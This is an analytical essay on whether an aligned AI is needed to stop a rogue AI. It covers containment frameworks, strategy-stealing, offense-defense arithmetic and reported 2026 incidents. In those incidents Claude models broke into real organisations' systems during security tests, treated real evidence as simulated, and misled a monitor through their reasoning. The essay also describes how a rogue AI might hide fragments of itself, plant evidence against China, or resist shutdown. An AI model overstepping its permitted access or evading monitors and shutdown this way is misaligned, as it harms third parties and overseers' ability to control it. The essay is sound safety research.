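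After learning the answer, the players in every run wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They were not sure which infrastructure to unplug first, or whether the government could shut down selected robots and vehicles. Those who discussed the public's role disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since some of the machines might be needed for the response. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

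The players' pessimism is weak evidence for premise 3, because the organizers wrote a scenario in which the agents had already spread everywhere. The deadlock over blame is stronger evidence, because it arose from a real conflict between responses and would arise again with smarter players. A rogue AI that understood this could gain time by planting evidence against China, without winning any technical contest. The players proposed better preparation, including faster analysis of attacks, a private channel to China about rogue AI, and backups for essential systems.

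### Containing it first and removing it later

Gruetzemacher's framework for this preparation separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. People need a response plan for the costly cases. No response can work in the impossible ones, so people have to change the conditions in advance to make regaining control possible, even if still costly. He also distinguishes hostile AI from accidents in which systems interact too fast for people to follow. For accidents, people need automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. A hostile AI adapts, so people have to escalate deliberately and hold each step until they have verified that it worked.

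| Class | Limits on infrastructure | Against a hostile AI | In an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None beyond a single data center | Closer monitoring, isolating systems, countermeasure AI | Automatic off switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Cutting networks, denying computing power, acting with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
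| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

Gruetzemacher would use each class of response only when the harm from the AI has grown to roughly match the harm the response would do. For Class 2, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, he also wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real. These requirements conflict when the threat is extinction. Suppose a shutdown would kill 10 million people and the AI would otherwise kill all 8 billion. Judged by expected deaths alone, the shutdown is worth ordering once the chance that the threat is real passes 1 in 800. Officials who waited for near certainty would probably act too late, but acting at 1 in 800 would almost always mean causing a disaster over a false alarm. Gruetzemacher proposes making the shutdown less deadly, for example through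 food reserves and backup power, so that leaders can risk it sooner.

The response has two stages, containment and neutralization. People first contain the AI by cutting off the data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate. They must then neutralize it, or get rid of it, before they restore what they cut off. Otherwise they face the same threat again, from an AI that has now seen how they respond.

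A contained AI could make itself very hard to remove. In Gruetzemacher's example, it splits itself into pieces and hides them on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when people seem to be relaxing the restrictions. With 1,000 pieces and no spare copies, the AI would almost certainly be lost if a cleanup wiped even 1 percent of the devices at random. With 100 copies of each piece, it would have about a 97 percent chance of surviving a cleanup that wiped 90 percent of the devices. The surest remedy is to replace the networks and computers or never reconnect them, but Gruetzemacher doubts that people would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

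Gruetzemacher therefore sees hunter/killer AI mainly as a tool for neutralization. It can't cut the rogue AI's power or network quickly, but after containment it would face an opponent that could no longer expand or coordinate freely. A weaker hunter might then be enough, though he thinks it would probably need as much freedom as the rogue AI. Containing the rogue AI first also creates a practical problem, because the hunter spreads over the same networks that containment cuts. People would have to carry it from site to site or reopen the network piece by piece.

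The most direct challenge to premise 3 comes from measures people put in place beforehand. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working unless people regularly renew a coded authorization, with the check built into the hardware, and power plants with physical off switches that no hacker can reach. Axios describes a similar 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, for AI chips that run only with a valid license. If people stop renewing the licenses, the chips stop, and nobody has to find the AI first. This takes planning but no great intelligence during a crisis. However, existing versions are not secure enough against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and countries would have to put the mechanism in all advanced chips. Like other security based on physical limits, it also depends on the people who control access.

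Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how to detect a rogue AI or verify that it is one, and he lists its failure to discuss international coordination among its main limitations. People also can't use it to determine in advance whether stopping a given superintelligence would involve heavy losses or be impossible.

### Which rogue AIs these measures could stop

The most important factors in Gruetzemacher's account of hostile AI are how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in the world's infrastructure. Existing measures could stop an AI that is neither very capable nor deeply embedded, such as one that resists shutdown on its developer's own servers. Weak agents that have spread across many devices would be harder to remove, and some might never go away, just as old computer viruses still circulate. But people could probably contain them, at considerable cost, with network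 restrictions and AI tools no better than today's.

A highly capable AI that has only just escaped is the most important case for premise 3. People could stop it without an equal AI, because it still depends on a few machines that they could identify and switch off. But they would have to notice it in time and act before it moved. Both would be difficult, because the AI would have every reason to hide until it had copies elsewhere, and people who spent a week arguing over who was responsible would act too late.

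None of these measures would do much more than delay a superintelligence that has already spread, hidden copies of itself, and secured its own power supply and robots. Premise 3 is most plausible in this case, though even an equally capable AI might lose if it arrived late, with less infrastructure and more restrictions.

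## What a defending AI would have to do

To stop a rogue AI, an equally capable aligned AI would have to find it, cut it off from computers and money, protect people and infrastructure in the meantime, remove it, and keep others like it from appearing. Premise 3 concerns only how intelligent the defender must be, but these tasks also require legal authority, public trust and access to other people's machines. Without these, even a highly intelligent defender could fail.

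### From finding the rogue AI to preventing the next one

To find a rogue AI, the defender has to see what is running on many machines that belong to other people. Searching is hard even for a company with full access to its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems, and found three. It missed a fourth, from January, which staff found in August while gathering files for outside investigators. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four cases and no others as serious. The models had not tried to hide what they did in those four cases.

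A rogue AI would hide, and it might know how investigators look for it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that developers train AI on the practices people use to detect malicious behavior and on public discussions of how to counter it.

Detection may also require several organizations to share what they know. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagine a logistics AI that passes its safety tests and then plants copies of itself in connected systems, calling them backups. Security monitors detect odd encrypted traffic, and a separate monitoring system detects that the AI is using more computing power than its job needs. A crisis center combines the two reports and isolates the AI in time, though a more careful AI might have left neither trace.

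Once the defender has found the rogue AI, it has to keep the rogue from getting computers to run on and money to pay for them. Denying it computers is easier in large data centers, whose owners are known, than on ordinary people's devices, where copies are hidden in Gruetzemacher's example. Banks could freeze accounts, and cloud companies could check who their customers are. Aligned AI systems might also take the legal work that a rogue AI would do for pay. Otto and SammyDMartin doubt that this would achieve much, since theft pays well, a law-abiding AI cannot compete for stolen money, and a takeover may not need much money. In one of the 2026 incidents, a Claude model could not find the money for something it needed, so it found a free substitute.

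The defender also has to protect whatever the rogue AI might attack. Otto and SammyDMartin speculate that biology today strongly favors attackers and computer security moderately favors them, while the balance in persuasion and physical defense is unclear or depends on the circumstances. AI would help both sides. In biology, it could help create new pathogens, but it could also detect outbreaks sooner and speed up countermeasures, perhaps including vaccines that spread from person to person. Unlike an attacker releasing a disease, the defender would need permission to release such a vaccine.

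Otto and SammyDMartin's "single domain theorem" holds that the whole defense fails if the attacker can win in any one area that is enough for a takeover. This is nearly true by definition, so its importance depends on how many such areas there are. Suppose there are five, and the defender has a 95 percent chance of holding each. If the outcomes are independent, it holds all five only 77 percent of the time. But Otto and SammyDMartin also recommend layers of defense that cover each other's gaps. An attacker that has to get past five layers in a row, each of which stops it half the time, succeeds only about 3 percent of the time. Putting several obstacles on each route to victory can therefore help offset the advantage an attacker gets from having many routes.

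To remove the rogue AI, the defender has to delete copies from machines it does not own, which is the job of the hunter/killer AI that Vermeer proposed. It also has to avoid wiping uninfected machines. If it inspects a billion devices and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it wipes a million by mistake, and some of those may run hospital equipment. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems restart in a diagnostic "safe mode" and stay there until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

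A defending AI would have to prevent other dangerous systems from appearing indefinitely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures and grades how ready the technology is for each. Fifteen face no technical hurdles, including inspections of data centers and records of chip shipments. Twelve need significant work, and eight have no working prototypes. Those eight include chips that report their own location, controls on consumer computers, and AI auditors that would monitor AI development. The auditing is the part of this work best suited to a defending AI. Barnett and colleagues hope to avoid controls on consumer computers, but they accept that this may be impossible if advanced models have spread or dangerous AI comes to need very little computing power.

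Deterring a rogue AI from attacking at all would help. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that sanctions and legal liability may have no effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own electricity. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful, since strong defenses make a takeover harder to plan. Both may be right, because an AI that does not fear punishment may still hold back if it expects to fail. However, Otto and SammyDMartin note that an AI facing replacement or deletion might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Defenses would deter such an AI only if they left it no chance at all.

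### Why an equally capable defender could still lose

Premise 3 makes a comparable AI necessary, but it does not follow that one would be enough. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that in many scenarios it would not be. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Byrnes argues that powerful good AGIs could fail to stop bad ones because attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs, and the good AGIs have limited resources. They would also have to prevent new bad AGIs from arising while fighting the ones that exist.

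The offense-defense balance is how much effort defense takes for each unit of effort put into attack. If defense takes five times as much, an AI defending against an equally capable attacker with equal resources is at a serious disadvantage. In a short forum note, Thiessen gives the example of an AI guarding a house. It can't just wait for attacks, because another AI might cut off the power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser. To protect the house properly, it would have to monitor and control a huge part of the outside world.

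People would reasonably hesitate to grant that much control, because a misaligned AI might behave just as well as an aligned one until it had the power it wanted. But this caution would also weaken a defender that was in fact aligned. The defender would have only the chips and electricity that people were willing to divert from other uses, while a rogue AI could put everything it had into the fight.

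Byrnes does not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems. He sees three drastic options that might:

- forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI;
- using friendly AGIs that do not have to accept correction from people;
- building a massive defense against all AGIs after one has caused a catastrophe.

He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of them. Safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous. The last option also depends on a catastrophe that is bad enough to change minds but leaves people able to build the defense.

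A rogue AI also has handicaps, because it has to conceal itself and because people and companies may refuse to deal with an AI that nobody can vouch for. These handicaps matter less as it gains its own electricity supply and robots, so Byrnes's argument is strongest when people find the rogue AI late. If he is right, the equally capable aligned AI in premise 4 is a remedy only if people also give it extraordinary power, which makes preventing dangerous systems more attractive.

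### The law, borders and the defender's advantages

Otto and SammyDMartin think the law would hold a defender back. They assume a world with several AIs powerful enough to take over, and a defender that reliably does what its owner intends. The defender has to obey the law because its owner does, while a rogue AI can break into servers, manipulate people and spend stolen money in any country. They compare five legal forms a defender could take.

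| Form | What it could do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' own systems | Has few legal options on anyone else's servers |
| Police | Act against an AI that breaks the law | Has to wait for a crime and stop at the border |
| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Usually can't act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| Secret service | Operate covertly at home and abroad | May escalate a conflict if someone discovers it |
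| Sovereign | Use any power the constitution gives a government | May need a democratic mandate that voters refuse |

A defending AI that acted as a security company would threaten people least, but it could do little about an AI running on servers around the world. One that acted as a sovereign could do far more, but if its goals were flawed, its rule could itself amount to an AI takeover.

If an AI could gain power entirely by legal means, such as persuasion, police would have no crime to act on. An owner might also want their AI to take over, so others might need to stop even an AI that does exactly what its owner intends. Or the owner might not believe that the AI was dangerous. In either case, Otto and SammyDMartin suggest that only an official police AI might have permission to stop it, and only after it had broken a law.

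They consider the legal constraints fairly hard, though they accept that governments could loosen them at some risk to citizens. The constraints may be softer than that, since the law can already let a government remove hostile software from other people's machines. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had deleted hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without first asking the owners. But the announcement came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws the hackers had used, and the operation covered only computers in the United States. Gruetzemacher expects that no country could manage a widely spread AI without either getting other countries to cooperate or violating their sovereignty.

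Obeying the law also has advantages. As Otto and SammyDMartin acknowledge, a defender may have legal money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of authorities. It can run openly in large data centers, and it can ask a bank to freeze an account or a company to hand over its logs, where a rogue AI would have to break in or deceive someone. These advantages are greatest in finding the rogue AI and cutting it off, which both depend on other people's help, but they are smallest when it runs on machines whose owners or governments refuse to cooperate.

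### Obedience and effectiveness

An AI is corrigible if it is willing to let its overseers correct it, retrain it or shut it down. People would want a powerful defender to be corrigible in case its goals turned out to be wrong. But a rogue AI wouldn't have to beat a corrigible defender if it could trick the overseers into switching the defender off. The defender could guard against this by ignoring shutdown orders whenever it judged that someone had deceived its overseers, but then nobody could stop it if that judgment was mistaken. Byrnes's options include friendly but uncorrectable AGIs, which would carry this same risk.

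The researcher Max Harms argues, according to Wilbin's introduction to an interview with him, that a goal such as making the world good gives an AI reasons to resist shutdown. He would instead train AI with deference to human control as its only goal. The goal of stopping a rogue AI would also give a defender a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't pursue that goal while switched off. A defender trained Harms's way would fight the rogue AI only because its overseers told it to, and would stop when they told it to. That removes its reason to resist them, but it doesn't protect against overseers who are deceived or corrupt.

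Oversight also takes time, which is part of the safety tax: the speed or ability an AI gives up to be aligned and overseen. Suppose each of the defender's actions takes ten seconds, and a person needs ten minutes to approve one. If one action in a hundred needs approval, a hundred actions take about 27 minutes instead of 17. If one in ten does, they take nearly two hours. People could approve whole classes of action in advance, but then nobody would review the individual actions.

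Safety measures especially limit an AI's ability to hack. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that block cyberattacks, and later ran them on the records of three of the 2026 incidents. The filters would have stopped all three, and flagged more than 40 percent of the steps in each. The company leaves such filters off during security tests because they flag so much. A defender that had to break into machines would presumably need them off as well.

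### Evidence from the 2026 security tests

Those incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of AI in this kind of work. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported that three of its models had compromised systems at three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated these mainly as operational failures. In September it withdrew that judgment in an alignment assessment, which also added the fourth incident.

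In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Across seven runs, four models gained access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic found two recurring faults. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

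Claude Mythos 5 did worst. It kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation. When researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized only about 1 percent as signs of the real internet. The researchers also reran a crucial moment with stronger signs that the target was real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.

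A defending AI would constantly have to distinguish a rogue AI's servers from a hospital's, and systems it had permission to enter from those it did not. Its task would give it a reason to conclude that a server belonged to the rogue AI and that it had permission to enter.

It would also have to remember its limits during long operations. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when researchers reminded it which systems it could touch just before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when three steps of its own work came between the reminder and the decision. When told plainly that it was dealing with the live internet, the model abandoned its original attack in every rerun, although in 22 percent of them it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

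The configuration error let the models reach the internet, but a defending AI would be given access deliberately. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model again took unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Some findings are more encouraging. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models hid their actions, worked with other agents or pursued goals beyond the task. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the test designed to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. A rate near one in three is still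 far too high for a system with access to the world's networks, though the test may overstate how often the models would cause severe harm elsewhere.

Another AI could monitor the defender, but the defender's mistakes can mislead the monitor too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behavior reliably. With such monitors in place and people approving each intrusion, today's models could help trace a rogue AI, but they have not proved trustworthy enough to hunt one through other people's machines by themselves.

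## Whether holding most of the AI power is enough

If most advanced AI systems are aligned, a rogue AI would be heavily outnumbered. Byrnes expects its opponents to be at a disadvantage in any single fight, but they could withstand this because they would have far more chips, money and allies. How much this lead helps depends on whether the rogue AI can do things its opponents cannot match.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

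The best-known argument that a large lead is enough is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the rest.

1. People divide their share into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI.
2. Whatever strategy the misaligned AI uses to gain influence, each group uses a counterpart of it.
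3. That makes 100 equal competitors with equally good strategies, so each can expect 1 percent of the influence over the long-run future.
4. Together, the 99 groups can expect 99 percent.

Step 2 is the strategy-stealing assumption. If a misaligned AI could get rich by designing medicines, an aligned AI could design medicines too and pay the profits into a different account. Christiano requires the influence gained this way to be flexible. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need to be able to decide later what to do with it.

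The 99 percent is an average, so if a single winner takes everything, it means a 99 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of getting nothing.

Christiano builds on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a fixed amount of power among the players. The games are symmetric, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. Suppose one coalition has at least k times as many players as its opponents, where k is a whole number. It can form k teams the size of the opposing side and have each team choose its actions the way the opponents do. By symmetry, each team expects the same share as the opponents, who therefore can't expect more than 1/(k + 1) of the power, or 1 percent when k = 99. But a coalition with 60 percent of the players can form only one team as large as the other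 40 percent, so the theorem guarantees it only half the power.

A minority gets no useful guarantee. For example, suppose 100 players each name a number from one to a million, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a random number, they will almost certainly win the whole prize. The argument is therefore not reassuring if misaligned AI ever gets the larger share.

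The theorem also assumes that the majority knows enough about its opponents' strategy to copy it. Taylor considers this a major problem in practice, because the best way to gain resources depends on a group's circumstances. A plan to exploit a flaw in one bank's software is no use to a group that deals with another bank. The group would instead have to copy how its opponents turn circumstances into plans, and Taylor leaves open how it could do that.

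Christiano concedes that the assumption "isn't really true". He treats it as a good approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail.

### Differences between the two sides

Christiano considers alignment the most important of the eleven. If people can build very capable AI but can't align it, building such an AI is a good strategy for gaining influence, but one that people can't copy. A partial failure would matter much less. Suppose aligned AI holds 99 units of resources and unaligned AI holds 1, and safety measures halve what aligned AI gets out of each unit. Its 99 units then count as 49.5, and if influence is proportional to effective resources, its share falls only from 99 percent to about 98.

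Getting aligned AI to 99 percent of the resources may be the harder problem. In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Rohin Shah says he mostly worries about people deploying AI without having solved alignment, in which case he would expect misaligned AI to get most of the resources. He thinks the 99-to-1 split could arise if AI improves gradually and people mostly solve alignment but still build a few misaligned systems by accident or through malice.

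People are also easier to harm than machines. An aligned AI has to keep people alive, partly because it can't work out what they want without them. A misaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people could not make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complex infrastructure. An attacker could also redirect an aligned AI without hurting anyone, by changing the minds of the people it serves. Those people could protect themselves by refusing to talk to anyone outside controlled settings, but few would accept that.

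Some goals are easier to pursue than others. Misaligned AI systems whose goals are simple to write down might agree on a compromise and act as one efficient coalition, while people might struggle to form 99 coalitions that work as well. People also want things other than long-run influence. If the AI puts its 1 percent of resources entirely into gaining influence and people put in only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI can expect about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. Christiano doubts that most of these differences matter much, though he is unsure about several.

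People might also be unable to observe or understand a misaligned AI's long-term strategy, as Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to these debates, points out in the same comments. Christiano replies that an aligned AI only has to search for good strategies in the same way as its opponent, without needing to watch it. This is how "strategy stealing" works in game theory, where a player uses a strategy the opponent could have used.

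This reply works if the aim is to keep a share of influence, but stopping a rogue AI requires finding it. Christiano himself expects a large human coalition to stop a minority from doing harm rather than copy it, which would be much harder if the minority hid. Taylor notes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it.

### Threats and mutual ruin

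Taylor's theorem covers only contests over a fixed amount. In Christiano's counterexample, 99 percent of agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't use the same strategy to win its share back.

In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* (2026), Wei Dai models this as a game between A and B, which at most one of them can win. Both value their own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button that gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B gets the same choice. If B passes too, each has an even chance of winning.

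If A passes, B would press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can therefore expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. Pressing first would be worth 1.8 to A, but surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders even though it has the same button and could use it first.

A surrenders only if it values B's victory at more than 1.8, or 60 percent of the value of its own. Two rival governments may value each other's victory that highly, but people facing a superintelligence that would kill them all would value its victory at close to zero, so they would press the button. The game therefore doesn't show that they should surrender to such an AI. Christiano's version of the threat is harder to dismiss, because the minority demands only half of the future. A cautious majority might agree to that rather than risk losing everything.

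Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replies to Wei Dai that once people have almost completely solved alignment, the contest over long-run resources is close to fixed-sum, with a few notable exceptions. Wei Dai answers that the possibility of a ruinous war gives the more reckless side bargaining power even if nobody starts one, just as nobody presses the button in the game.

### Corrigibility and good values

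Wei Dai also sees a conflict between competing well and staying corrigible. A corrigible AI respects its users' wishes even when they are mistaken, and a misaligned AI can exploit those mistakes. He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may know that your opponent is taking better positions, but you can't do the same unless you hand every decision to an AI that plays only to win.

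Christiano answers that users don't need to know which positions are good. They can ask the AI to make them money and keep them in control of it, and the AI can work out how. It would aim at what they would want on reflection, not just what they want at the moment. But Wei Dai points out that such an AI might resist someone's attempt to switch it off if it decided that the person, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano accepts that people may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases to be safe.

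A steady loss of efficiency from enforcing corrigibility would be tolerable with 99 percent of the resources, just as the halved output was, but it might not be with 55 percent. A few large mistakes could do far more damage. Christiano worries in particular that people will hand their resources to some misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, which would shrink the majority.

Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk whether agents with good values could compete even if aligning AI required nothing extra. He distinguishes the problem of waste that everyone would like to avoid from the problem of rivals whose values give them an advantage. In Wei Dai's simple model of the waste, two players each own half a galaxy and can spend some of it to compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to what each spends. Each ends up spending half of what it owns, and they split the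 new galaxy evenly. They would also have split it evenly if both had spent a tenth as much, so both would gain from a deal to spend less.

No such deal is possible with what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, the desire to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Suppose an AI could reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster by burning up the whole of this one. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips would refuse, because it needs the material, but one with locust-like values would accept. Carlsmith also mentions more ordinary handicaps for an AI with good values, which may refuse to lie or steal, have frail humans to protect, and stop to reflect while others act.

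He concludes that the best futures would probably require people to keep locust-like values from competing freely, despite the risk that this much control leads to tyranny or stagnation. One person who replied to the talk is less worried, giving about an 80 percent chance that war in space favors the defender and estimating that ignoring the problem would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. Neither has much evidence about how war in space would go. For a fight with a rogue AI on Earth, moral limits and human frailty matter more. No progress in alignment would remove them, because they come from the values people would want the AI to have.

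### Barak's argument from relative power

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His argument does not assume that anyone copies the AI's strategy. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If North Korea were sent back 200 years, it might well rule the world, but today it ranks 178th in income per person. Barak infers that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others, not on its absolute power. He agrees that humanity would be doomed if only one superintelligence existed and it wanted to destroy humanity.

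Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power, which can be used for attack, defense or neutral work done for profit. The world is fairly orderly today because defense, policing and other safety efforts have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states can muster. AI will make both sides more effective. It may help attackers more, but not infinitely more, so Barak expects order to hold as long as defenders have a large enough lead.

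Neutral uses of computing power, which serve neither attack nor defense, can greatly reduce the advantage of holding most of the AI power. Suppose aligned AI has 99 percent of the world's computing power, but its owners put only 5 percent of that into defense because the rest earns money. Defenders then have about 5 units for each unit the attackers have, rather than 99. If defense takes five times as much effort as attack, the two sides are about even. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety at all times.

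North Korea is also weak evidence that holding most of the power is enough. The United States is vastly stronger, but it did not stop North Korea from building the bomb and could not easily take it away now. Its greater power has kept North Korea poor and contained, but North Korea can still kill millions of people. Containment also works partly because North Korea's leader fears retaliation, which might not deter a rogue AI.

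Adding up computing power also ignores differences in the AIs' quality, which is the same problem as giving Vermeer's hunter more hardware. Barak's argument counts against premise 3 only if extra chips can make up for weaker AI. Christiano's argument doesn't show whether they can, since it requires each of his 99 groups to gain influence as effectively as the misaligned AI.

One commenter replying to Barak accepts that things would probably go well if many countries and companies reached superintelligence together and most of their systems were aligned. But the commenter expects power to be much more concentrated, and the most powerful AI to be misaligned, because companies that put effort into alignment will progress more slowly. Barak answers that alignment makes AI more useful, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. Others object that an AI pretending to be aligned would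 look just as useful until it was too late.

Barak's later posts are more guarded. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists loss of control among the possible disasters.

### Many lethal technologies in a few years

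Another commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* expects superintelligent AI to produce about a century of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal inventions. Aligned AI would have to find a defense against each one in time, and the commenter expects it to miss at least one.

Barak took this to mean that attackers have an infinite advantage, and said he saw no reason to believe that. He repeated that he wasn't promising safety, only that people should be able to hold off rogue AI systems that are "completely dominated". The commenter replied that the advantage doesn't have to be infinite. Deflecting an asteroid takes finite knowledge and effort, but nobody in 1825 could have managed it within a few years. For some technologies, the only defense may be to stop anyone from using them.

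Greenblatt tested Barak's view with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems might fail to recognize. He thinks 50 experts with ten years and plenty of money could probably make them and kill most of humanity unless someone stopped the project. Barak would expect 5,000 experts working on defense to have a good chance against those 50, but Greenblatt doubts that would be enough. Mirror-image antibiotics might protect people, but they would not save most large plants. He thinks the attackers' advantage could be well over 100 to 1, which would cancel a 99-to-1 lead in resources even if every defender worked on nothing else. Another commenter finds the attack implausible, and Greenblatt thinks US intelligence agencies might stop such a project fairly easily if they tried.

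Barak and Greenblatt also disagree about how much harder it is to kill nearly everyone than to kill most people. Barak thinks killing 99 percent of people might be ten or more times as hard as killing 90 percent. Greenblatt guesses it would be about twice as hard, and adds that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to win. If it began with 0.1 percent of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95 percent of everyone else's, it would have about twice as much as all the survivors combined.

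A numerical example illustrates the commenter's argument about many technologies. Suppose ten lethal technologies appear, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of stopping each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Raising each chance to 99 percent gives 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. But if 50 such technologies appear, even a 99 percent chance of stopping each gives only about a 61 percent chance of stopping them all. A defense that is very likely to stop any single threat may therefore be inadequate over five years.

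The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent, and this could change the result in either direction.

| Chance of stopping each of ten threats | All ten defenses succeed or fail together | Independent outcomes | No two defenses ever fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

Defenses would tend to succeed or fail together if they all relied on the same thing, such as finding rogue AI systems before they could build anything. Good detection would then stop all ten threats, which is the best case for Barak. But if detection failed, every other defense would fail too. Aligned AI systems that shared a hidden flaw would create the same danger.

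Defenders could also learn from each threat they survive. If they start with a 5 percent chance of failure and halve it after each success, they stop all ten threats about 90 percent of the time, the same as if every defense were 99 percent reliable. But they would need enough time between threats to learn, and ten threats in five years would come six months apart on average. A rogue AI could choose which technology to use and when, and it would presumably pick the one its opponents were least ready for.

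## How far behind a defending AI can be

A large lead in chips helps less if the AI running on them is out of date. The best aligned AI might trail a rogue AI because its developers gave up time and capability to keep it safe, or because the rogue escaped from a company that was already ahead. People can measure this lag in months or in capability, and a lag that is short in months can still be large in capability.

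In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measure the gap in both time and ability for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. From January to May 2026, the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. About 8 points also separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from its GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The gap in months matters to a defender that can hold out until it catches up, but the gap in ability matters more if it has to fight now.

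### Converting months into ability

Takeoff speed connects the two measures. Suppose what an AI can do with a given amount of computing power doubles every T months, and the defender is L months behind. The rogue AI then gets g = 2^(L/T) times as much out of each chip. If defense also takes k times as much effort as attack, the defender needs at least k × g times the rogue AI's computing power. The table uses k = 5 only as an illustration.

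| Ability doubles every | Defender's lag | Gap in ability (g) | Computing power needed, relative to the rogue AI's | Defender's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 4 | 20 times | 95% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 16 | 80 times | 98.8% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 64 | 320 times | 99.7% |

The first and last rows have the same lag in months, but the faster takeoff makes it 16 times as expensive to offset.

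By the same formula, a defender with R times the rogue AI's computing power can be up to T × log2(R/k) months behind. With R = 99 and k = 5, the limit is almost 13 months if ability doubles every three months and about 4 months if it doubles every month. If the defender's owners commit only a twentieth of their chips to the fight, R falls to about 5 and the defender can't be behind at all.

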